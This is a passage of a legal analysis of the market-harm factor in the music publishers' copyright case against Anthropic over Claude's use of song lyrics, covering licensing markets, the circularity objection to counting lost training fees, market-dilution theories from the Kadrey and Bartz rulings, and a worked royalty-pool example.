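Anthropic has the burden of proof, and the *Campbell* Court warned that a defendant would struggle without "favorable evidence about relevant markets". Showing that Claude alone has done little damage isn't enough.

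In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the same three possible harms the publishers claim: copied output, lost fees for training licenses, and market dilution. Market dilution raises separate problems from the other two.

### Who pays for free lyrics

Anyone can read lyrics online for free, as Anthropic points out, but on a licensed site someone other than the reader pays for them.

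The publishers license their lyrics to LyricFind and Musixmatch, companies that gather lyrics from many publishers and sublicense them to search engines like Google and websites like Lyrics.com. They also license lyrics to Genius, Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook and YouTube, among others. People use these services to look up lyrics, identify a song from a line they remember, and find translations. The publishers say Claude has reproduced their lyrics in response to all three kinds of request.

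If so, the publishers could lose money in two ways. First, a lyrics site that loses visitors earns less from advertising and has less reason to pay for its license.

The second and more serious harm is the loss of licensees. Google gets its lyrics from companies that pay the publishers. If Anthropic may show the same lyrics for free, Google could reasonably ask why it should keep paying. This would hurt the publishers even if few people asked Claude for lyrics, because licensees care about what the law lets their competitors do. The publishers argue that widespread copying of this kind would destroy their ability to license lyrics at all. They would probably be right if chatbots could lawfully recite any song on request.

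The book rulings don't help Anthropic much here. Chhabria wrote that a model able to generate significant portions of the authors' books would threaten the market for them. He contrasted this with Google's book search, which let users see up to 16% of a book, but in scattered pieces. He noted that a continuous block of that size would have raised "a very different question". The publishers say Claude gave them whole songs.

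If every AI company did the same as Anthropic, the harm to the lyric-licensing market would depend on how "the same" is defined. The market could collapse if they all ran chatbots that recite songs to anyone who asks, but it would barely be affected if their chatbots had good guardrails and only occasionally leaked a verse.

### The evidence on interest in online lyrics

According to PayAuthors, Anthropic's main evidence is an expert analysis that found Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics. Public accounts of the case include this conclusion but not the analysis's data or method, or the publishers' criticisms of it.

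A convincing study would need a comparison. For example, an economist could track traffic to lyrics pages before and after Claude's release, both for songs that Claude recited readily in 2023 and for songs it didn't know. If Claude was taking readers, traffic should have fallen more for the songs it could recite. Steady overall interest in lyrics would be much weaker evidence, because interest might have grown without Claude.

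Even a good study could easily miss a drop in visits to lyrics sites caused by Claude. If the sites got 100 million visits a day and Claude took away 1,000 of them, the loss would be 0.001%, far less than the ordinary variation from one day to the next.

The dates of the expert's study also matter, because a result from a period when guardrails were blocking most lyrics would be weak evidence of what happens when a chatbot supplies them.

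The analysis is probably decent evidence that Claude has done little damage so far, which answers *Campbell*'s first question. It is much weaker evidence on the second, because it can't show what would happen if every chatbot recited lyrics without a license.

The publishers' evidence of actual losses also looks thin. When Judge Lee refused them an injunction in March 2025, she found no evidence that they had lost deals or had to accept worse terms in their existing lyric licensing, according to Loeb & Loeb. A year later, the section of their motion on lyric licensing still named no licensee that had left or paid less, and argued instead that Claude "threatens" this revenue. The gap matters less now because Anthropic has to prove fair use, whereas the publishers had to prove irreparable harm to get an injunction. But Judge Lee may well raise the missing evidence again.

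### Remixes, sheet music and greeting cards

The publishers also license lyrics for remixes, samples, interpolations (new recordings of part of an old song), sheet music, karaoke products, books, magazines, greeting cards and merchandise. They say Claude combines their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways and so takes over this market.

The claim of harm to lyric licensing is weaker than the claim about lyrics sites. Someone who looks up a song wants the words, and Claude can supply them. A greeting card company that wants to print a famous line already knows the words and pays for permission, which Claude can't give. The company would still need a license to sell a card with a line copied from Claude's output. And a person who asks Claude to blend two songs for a friend's birthday would not have bought a remix license.

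Sheet music and karaoke are more plausible examples of harm. A guitarist who gets the lyrics and chords from Claude may not buy the songbook. The publishers can cite *Dr. Seuss*, in which the appeals court treated the market for adaptations as an important part of what a copyright owner controls.

The publishers also complain that some of Claude's altered lyrics could damage a song's reputation. That probably doesn't count as market harm, since it isn't substitution. They also couldn't claim a lost licensing fee for a mash-up that really is a parody. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court reasoned that songwriters rarely license people to mock them, so the law protects no market for such licenses.

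### Deals to train on music and text

All of these losses depend on what Claude outputs. If Judge Lee treats training and output as separate uses, she may count these losses only against the output. But a training license is lost as soon as Anthropic trains on a lyric without paying, even if Claude never outputs any of it.

The publishers say copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they themselves have licensed works for training to several companies, including Udio and Klay Vision. They cite *VHT v. Zillow*, a case about property photos, in which the Ninth Circuit held that licensing a "handful" of works was enough to show a market was more than hypothetical.

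Music trade groups gave more examples in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). (The RIAA represents American record companies.) The main ones are:

| AI or data company | Product | Music companies | Reported or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | AI music platform | Kobalt | August 2025 |
| Musixmatch | Lyrics and music data | The publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner | October 2025 |
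| Stability AI | Music creation tools | Universal, Warner | October and November 2025 |
| Udio | AI music generator | Universal, Warner, Merlin | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Klay Vision | AI music platform | Universal, Sony, Warner | November 2025 |

These deals are good evidence that AI companies will pay to train on music. They are weaker evidence of a market for licenses to train general-purpose chatbots on lyrics, because none of the companies in the table makes such a chatbot. A company that sells machine-made songs needs songs far more than Anthropic does. The Musixmatch deals are the closest comparison because they cover lyrics, but Musixmatch was already in the lyrics business. Universal was also suing Udio when the two made their deal, so the price may partly reflect the value of settling the lawsuit.

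The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) presents evidence from book and news publishers about general-purpose AI. It lists 15 companies that have licensed text, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In March 2026, for instance, *The Wall Street Journal* reported a deal between Meta and News Corp worth up to $50 million a year. Anthropic isn't on the list, and the associations call it a "holdout".

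The list makes it hard to argue that chatbot makers never pay for text. But it doesn't separate training from retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up a current article to answer a question. A company might pay for fresh news without believing it needs a license to train on old articles.

The RIAA also cites a forecast that the market for AI training data will be worth about $23 billion in 2034, and the publishers' associations cite one of about $18 billion. Both forecasts cover training data of every kind, so they are of little use for estimating the market for lyrics.

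### Would licensing be practical?

Anthropic has long argued that licensing can't work at the scale it needs. It told the Copyright Office in 2023 that always requiring licenses would "effectively lock up access to the vast majority of works". In *Bartz*, it argued that the cost of making deals with authors would exceed the benefit.

Licensing is a serious problem for the web as a whole, where millions of people own the text and most have never licensed anything. It's much less of a problem for songs, because a few large publishers control many of them, and LyricFind and Musixmatch already collect rights from many publishers. The RIAA and its allies add that the difficulty of licensing some works doesn't mean all works should be free. Anthropic can license the works that are available and leave out the rest.

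In a brief supporting Anthropic, the technology trade group CCIA (2026) and two allies quote the Supreme Court's statement in the Sony videotape case that copyright never gave an owner "complete control over all possible uses of his work". They also rely on *Oracle*, where the Court worried about letting one company "hold the key" to new programs. The first point is sound, but the second applies poorly to lyrics. Anthropic itself says it had no particular need for these songs, so their owners have little control over the development of new models.

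### The circularity objection

Anthropic's stronger reply is that the law recognizes no market for training licenses that the publishers could lose. Early in the case, Anthropic (2024) similarly told the court that training on lyrics "does not harm any cognizable market", meaning one the law takes into account. It repeated the point about training licenses in its April 2026 motion, according to PayAuthors.

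Suppose a license to train on a song costs $10. Anthropic trained on 499 songs and paid nothing, so the publishers would say they lost $4,990. But if the training was fair use, Anthropic needed no permission and owed them nothing. The judge therefore can't know whether there was a loss until she has decided whether the training was fair, which is the question the loss was supposed to help her answer.

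Without some limit, this argument would also let copyright owners show market harm in every case, because any copier could have offered to pay a fee. The Ninth Circuit made this observation in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), which concerned a school choir's use of part of a pop song. The choir won even though the company suing it licensed custom arrangements.

Both judges in the 2025 book cases accepted the objection, which is significant because they disagreed sharply about dilution. Chhabria relied on *Tresóna* and held that lost fees for licensing a "transformative purpose" don't count as market harm. He wrote that it was "irrelevant" whether a training market existed or was likely to develop. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed in the authors' favor that such a market could develop, but held that it "is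 not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit."

### The reply from *Texaco*

The best answer to the objection comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from research journals and filed them for later use. Texaco argued that the publishers' lost photocopying fees shouldn't count, because it would owe them only if the copying was unfair.

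The federal appeals court in New York acknowledged the danger of circularity and limited it by telling judges to ignore fees that exist only in theory and count those from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Journal publishers had already set up a clearinghouse through which companies could pay for photocopies, but Texaco chose not to use it. The court counted the lost fees and ruled against Texaco, even though the market was fairly new. One judge dissented because he thought the reasoning was still circular, since companies would pay for photocopies only if courts told them they had to.

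The music publishers can make the same argument about training. Udio, Klay and others are paying for licenses, and Anthropic could have afforded to. The Association of American Publishers and its allies add that it is "equally circular" to ignore a market because it is new, since owners could then never benefit from a new use of their work. That is fair as a general point, but it doesn't answer Chhabria's reason for disregarding the training market, which was that the use was transformative. That reason would apply equally to a long-established market.

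*Texaco* has the same limitation, because the scientists wanted the articles for much the same purpose as any other reader of the journal. In 2006, the same appeals court decided *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, about a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced small images of concert posters. The posters' owner had a licensing business and had offered the book's publisher a license. The court distinguished *Texaco* because the book used the posters for a different purpose, and held that the lost fees didn't count. The RIAA and its allies describe *Bill Graham* as a case in which the owner failed to demonstrate any market, but they omit the holding on lost fees, which is the most awkward part of the decision for them.

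A better precedent for the publishers is *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), from the same court. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its customers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court considered this somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost fees, and it ruled against TVEyes. So at least in New York, lost fees still count when a use is modestly transformative. But TVEyes delivered Fox's own programs to its customers, so the decision applies more closely to Claude reciting lyrics than to the training alone.

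In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), Judge Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. He had already found that Ross's use wasn't transformative, so his ruling is compatible with Chhabria's. Under the approach all three trial judges took, lost training fees count against a developer only when the first factor already weighs against it. The Copyright Office's 2025 report went further, concluding that the fourth factor weighs against unlicensed training wherever licenses are available, but that view doesn't bind Judge Lee.

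The three rulings don't settle how to treat a use that is only partly transformative. Under Chhabria's rule, a purpose is either transformative or not, while under *Warhol* it is a matter of degree. If Judge Lee finds that Anthropic's purpose partly overlaps with the publishers', she could reasonably give the lost fees some weight, and the deals signed since she called the harm to this market speculative in March 2025 would then matter a lot. If she finds the training highly transformative, as both judges in the book cases did, more deals probably wouldn't help the publishers.

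## Whether machine-written lyrics count as market harm

Both judges in the book cases refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm, but they disagreed about market dilution, the claim that large numbers of machine-written works lower the earnings of human-written works even without copying them. Guardrails against reciting existing lyrics don't help Anthropic against this claim, because Claude can still write new songs.

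### Why dilution might count

The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in its May 2025 report on AI training. Section 107 requires judges to consider "the effect of the use" on the market for a work, and the Office read those words to cover more than sales lost to infringing copies. It reasoned that if thousands of machine-written romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones on which the model trained. Concord Music Group and the other publishers quote its warning that the "speed and scale" of AI create a serious risk of dilution. In the Office's view, authors would face more competition for each sale, and audiences would have more trouble finding their work. Each human author's share of royalty pools could also shrink.

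The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", and its report doesn't bind judges.

The following month, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California argued more fully in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that copyright exists to give people a reason to create. He wrote that a product that can generate endless competing books weakens that reason, whether or not the new books infringe. He answered *Campbell*'s rule that only substitution counts by saying that indirect substitution counts too, as when someone buys a machine-written romance novel instead of a human-written one.

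He expected the damage to vary widely by author and type of work. People who want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would still buy it, but a lesser-known Johnson biography could lose many of its readers. AI probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but it could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more exposed than most novels, because their readers mainly want clear information and care less about who wrote it.

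No court had relied on dilution before. Chhabria's explanation was that fair-use cases usually compare an original with one later work, which can take only a few sales, or concern a tool like Google's book search, which can at most show people the originals. A language model, by contrast, can generate "literally millions of secondary works".

He also had to distinguish *Sega v. Accolade*, where the copying led to competing games. He wrote that Accolade's games didn't benefit from the creative expression in Sega's programs, because Accolade wanted only the technical requirements. Llama writes better because it trained on authors' creative expression, so he didn't regard its competition as legitimate in the same sense.

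Chhabria's discussion carries less weight than its length and confidence suggest. The plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence, so he could have reached the same result without deciding whether dilution counts. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary in its fair-use index, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes indirect substitution as only "potentially cognizable".

### Alsup's answer

Two days before Chhabria ruled, Judge Alsup had rejected the theory in his *Order on Fair Use*. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing books but held that this made no legal difference. He compared the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors. Citing *Sega*, he reasoned that the Copyright Act exists to advance original works, "not to protect authors against competition".

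Chhabria called the comparison to schoolchildren "inapt", mainly because one person with a model can produce far more than a class of children. But scale affects only how much competition there is. If competition from non-infringing works isn't the kind of harm copyright prevents, the number of those works doesn't matter. His argument therefore depends on his other point, that copying authors' expression made the competition possible.

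Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren also has a gap. Anthropic needs a fair-use defense because it made copies, which schoolchildren don't do when they read a book. It isn't obvious why a judge deciding whether to excuse those copies should ignore one of their predictable consequences.

On balance, Alsup's view fits the older cases better, but Chhabria's fits the broad wording of the statute. Judge Lee can follow either because, although *Sega* binds her, she could accept Chhabria's explanation of why it doesn't apply.

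### "Substitution, not competition"

Anthropic sides with Alsup. It argued in April that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition", as quoted by Complete Music Update. In its view, the question is whether Anthropic used a lyric for the same purpose as the original, not whether a transformative use "facilitated the entry of a new competitor". No particular lyric that Claude writes replaces any particular lyric in its training data.

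In a 2024 article, the law professor Matthew Sag similarly argued that only direct substitution counts, and that a model's output is relevant to market harm only if the output itself infringes. Chhabria cites the article for the distinction between direct and indirect substitution.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief supporting Anthropic argues that a loss counts under the fourth factor only if it comes from the use of something copyright protects. The rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" whose market mattered in *Campbell* would have used Orbison's song, while a new song with a similar story or sound would use nothing he owned. The foundation also relies on the holding in *Authors Guild v. Google* about sales lost when snippets give readers the facts they need. It treats a songwriter's style, like a fact, as something anyone may use even if the songwriter loses money as a result.

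If a new song contains a few copied lines, the foundation would count only the harm those lines cause. It cites a case in which a broadcaster used three seconds of news footage, and the Ninth Circuit saw no harm to the market for licenses to show the whole recording.

These are good arguments that the publishers can't own a style, but the publishers are suing over the copies Anthropic made of their lyrics during training. They cite the competition as a reason not to excuse those copies.

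The foundation has three answers to the claim that AI songs take streaming royalties from human ones. One is that a song someone makes with Claude is a third party's use, so it does not belong in the analysis of Anthropic's use. This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of Anthropic's defense, which relies heavily on what people do with Claude in science, business and education. If the analysis counts the benefits of what people do with Claude, it should also count the harms.

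The second answer is that songs that share no protected expression aren't substitutes in the legal sense. That would defeat the theory completely, but it assumes that substitutes must share protected expression, which Chhabria denied.

Finally, the foundation argues that only Congress should make new rules for new technologies. It recalls that portrait painters feared the camera, which could make thousands of images in the time it took to paint one, but that portrait painting later revived. The story is a useful warning against confident predictions but a poor legal comparison, because nobody had to copy paintings to build a camera.

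### The publishers' reply

In August the publishers relied on the rule about widespread use, according to PayAuthors. The rule helps them argue that the harm is large, because Judge Lee can look beyond Claude's own share of machine-written songs, which may be tiny. But it doesn't determine which kinds of loss count, so it doesn't resolve Anthropic's main objection.

In response, the publishers rely on Chhabria and the Copyright Office. They add that a flood of synthetic lyrics will "crowd out" new songwriters and discourage people from becoming songwriters.

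The publishers have a problem because the fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, and the works in the lawsuit include songs by Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones. By Chhabria's reasoning, those songs are like Agatha Christie's novels, because people who want to hear them are unlikely to settle for something Claude wrote. The songwriters most at risk are unknown, and many haven't written their songs yet. Chhabria acknowledged that owners whose works don't face meaningful competition from AI might be unable to defeat fair use.

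The royalty-pool argument is the publishers' way around this, because under it a famous song can lose money without losing a single listener.

### An illustrative royalty pool

Streaming services like Spotify put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it among rightsholders in proportion to streams. The numbers below are made up.

Suppose a pool of $1,000,000 covers 100 million streams in a month. A catalog with 10 million streams gets a tenth of the pool, or $100,000. Now add 5 million streams of AI songs. The pool stays the same, but it has to cover 105 million streams:

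$1,000,000 × 10/105 ≈ $95,238

The catalog has lost $4,762, or nearly 5%, although people played its songs as often as before. Every other human catalog loses the same percentage. In general, if human songs have *T* streams and AI songs add *a* more, each human catalog loses *a*/(*T* + *a*) of its income.

This loss is real, but it fits poorly with a theory of substitution because nobody in the example chose an AI song instead of one from the catalog. A new album by a human band would reduce the catalog's share in the same way, and no court would call that copyright harm. The publishers have a better legal argument if listeners switch from the catalog to AI songs. If all 5 million AI streams replaced plays of this catalog, it would keep 5 million of 100 million streams and earn $50,000.

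The example also assumes that the AI songs are paid from the same pool as the publishers. Streaming services pay separately for recordings and compositions. A song with no human author has no copyright in its composition, so it may not qualify for the payment publishers receive. If the service excludes such songs when it divides the money for compositions, they don't dilute the publishers' share. The pool may also grow if AI songs bring in new subscribers.

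Even a loss of $4,762 wouldn't count against Anthropic unless the evidence also showed that:

1. Claude, or models that companies trained in the same way, wrote the lyrics of the AI songs.
2. People stream those songs, and the service pays for the streams.
3. Training on copyrighted lyrics made the difference, because a model trained without them would have produced fewer or less popular songs.

This list resembles the questions Chhabria asked the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*. Their expert had cited reports of AI books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria asked whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with Sarah Silverman's memoir or any other plaintiff's book, how many sales they took, and how much Meta's training on copyrighted books worsened the threat. The plaintiffs had no answers. An expert for Meta found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales after the company released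 Llama 3.

Chhabria wrote that any evidence of dilution a jury could use would have sent the fourth factor to trial. If Judge Lee follows him, the publishers can get that factor to trial with much less evidence than they would need to win.

### Did Claude write the lyrics?

The publishers' main figure, reported by EconoTimes, is Oppenheim's count of nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. News accounts of the hearing don't explain where he got the number, which six months it covers, or how many requests Claude received in total. If he found the requests in the court-ordered sample of 5 million prompts and outputs, they make up about 2.4% of it, and the number across the whole service would be far higher. If 120,000 is the count for the whole service, and Claude handled 10 million conversations a day (an invented figure), the share is less than 0.01%.

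The figure shows that people use Claude to write lyrics, whereas the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* never showed that people used Llama to write books. But the figure doesn't show what happened to the lyrics. Some requests presumably came from people who wanted a verse for a birthday card or a joke about a colleague. Others may have come from songwriters, the people Claude supposedly displaces, who wanted help finding a rhyme.

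Requests like these can also count in Anthropic's favor. Chhabria held that the public benefits most relevant to the fourth factor are those connected with creating new expression, so a model's help with a song matters more than its help with someone's taxes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites Bronze, a company that works with musicians such as Disclosure and Jai Paul to make AI-assisted songs that sound different on each play.

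The publishers also point to AI songs on the Billboard charts, according to Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution, say music publishers*. The best-known examples are weak evidence about Claude. Xania Monet, an AI singer, reached several Billboard charts in 2025, but a human poet, Telisha Jones, writes most of the lyrics and uses the music generator Suno to turn them into songs. "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped a country downloads chart that year, which can take only a few thousand sales.

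Claude writes only text, so someone who wants a finished song has to get the music elsewhere, such as from Suno, which can also write the lyrics. A song made entirely with Suno is therefore not evidence of what Claude's output does to the market, though it may be relevant to what would happen if training on lyrics without permission became widespread.

The jingle example avoids the problem of streaming, since an advertiser can use Claude's words without uploading anything to Spotify. But the publishers would need evidence that advertisers are doing this and would otherwise have paid for lyrics like those in the lawsuit.

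Judge Lee had asked the publishers for specifics before her question about demand in October. When they sought an injunction, she concluded that their declarations about harm to songwriters "fail to identify any specific harm" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*). She was applying a stricter test then, but vague statements are unlikely to be much more persuasive under the fourth factor.

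### Do people listen to AI songs?

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most useful figures, because it has software that detects AI-generated music. By January 2026 it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than a third of the new music delivered to it. So even if all of the 120,000 requests had led to released songs, those songs would equal about two days of AI uploads to Deezer.

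Few people seem to play AI tracks. In 2025 Deezer said that they made up only about 0.5% of its streams and that most of those streams were fraudulent, meaning someone used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. Deezer says it withholds payment for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

If 500,000 AI streams are added to the original 100 million, about the proportion on Deezer, the hypothetical catalog loses roughly $500 of its $100,000. If the service refuses to pay for 70% of those AI streams, the loss falls to about $150. If Claude wrote the lyrics for one in ten of the AI songs people actually played, its share of the loss would be about $15.

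These figures are much better evidence of the present than of the future, and the fourth factor also covers potential markets. If AI songs reached a fifth of all streams, the same catalog would earn $80,000. A study commissioned by CISAC, the international confederation of societies representing songwriters and other creators, forecast in December 2024 that AI music would bring in about 20% of streaming services' music revenue by 2028. CISAC is an interested party, and the forecast mostly concerns programs that generate audio.

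Deezer's software also looks for AI-generated sound, which doesn't reliably show who wrote the words. It would count Xania Monet's songs as AI-generated even though their lyrics are human-written, but could miss a human band's recording of lyrics by Claude.

Universal's own statement to investors is the most damaging evidence against the publishers. According to Anthropic's filing, Universal said in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. That same month, its publishing companies told Judge Lee that the harm was "not hypothetical". Their argument relies on the same mechanism Universal was describing to investors. Universal also had good reason to be accurate, because companies can get into serious trouble for misleading investors.

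Universal's statement makes the publishers' claim of serious current harm difficult to believe, but it doesn't prove that dilution is zero. Universal has revenue of more than €11 billion a year, most of it from recordings rather than publishing, so it could lose €50 million and still reasonably call that immaterial. Universal was also describing the present, and it could consistently expect to lose more later.

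Anthropic needs this evidence because its expert analysis of interest in online lyrics covers a different market. It might show that people still visit lyrics sites, but it can't show whether new songs are reducing the royalties old ones earn.

The publishers also cite interviews that Anthropic conducted using Claude, in which creative professionals worried about "streaming platform saturation" and about AI endlessly generating new music. These fears may be sincere, and they come from Anthropic's own users, but they don't measure market harm.

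Research on images gives the theory some support. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated work. The number of images and total sales rose, but artists who didn't use AI lost ground. This is close to what Chhabria predicted, and he had named images as an especially vulnerable market. The finding may apply less to music, because listeners often care who is singing, while buyers of stock images usually just need a suitable picture.

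### Did training on lyrics make the difference?

Chhabria insisted that a judge should compare today's market with one in which companies trained their models without the copyrighted works, rather than one with no language models at all. If a model trained only on old folk songs, poems and ordinary prose could write nearly as many marketable lyrics, unlicensed copying wouldn't be the cause of most of the dilution.

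He had evidence that training on books made models more creative and better at producing long texts. That evidence doesn't easily apply to lyrics, which are short. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of songs written by models trained with and without lyrics.

The closest research is about prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by graduates of creative writing programs with passages by three AI models, including Claude, all written in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the researchers only prompted the models, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers finetuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the machine's passages.

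The study is strong evidence that training on a particular author's work can create a cheap and convincing competitor. It's much weaker evidence against Anthropic, which isn't accused of building a separate model for each songwriter. The experts preferred human writers to Claude when it had only its general training.

The publishers also have to decide whether their claim of market harm rests on the lyrics they sued over or on all copyrighted lyrics. Removing only the lyrics in the suit from Claude's training data would barely affect its ability to write a new song, because it would still have learned from a huge number of others. Removing all copyrighted lyrics might affect it a good deal. The rule about widespread conduct lets the publishers argue from the larger group, since it requires the court to consider what would happen if companies could copy every lyric for free. But the publishers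 want Judge Lee to look only at their own lyrics when she considers the purpose of the copying, and Anthropic can fairly object if they switch to everyone's lyrics when they argue market harm.

MLex reported Anthropic's argument that any one text has only a marginal effect. This helps Anthropic on the fourth factor, because it implies that training on lyrics did little to create competition for songwriters, but it also weakens Anthropic's reasons for copying the lyrics. Chhabria noticed a similar tension in Meta's defense, because training Llama on whole books made it better but also more likely to write books that compete with the originals.
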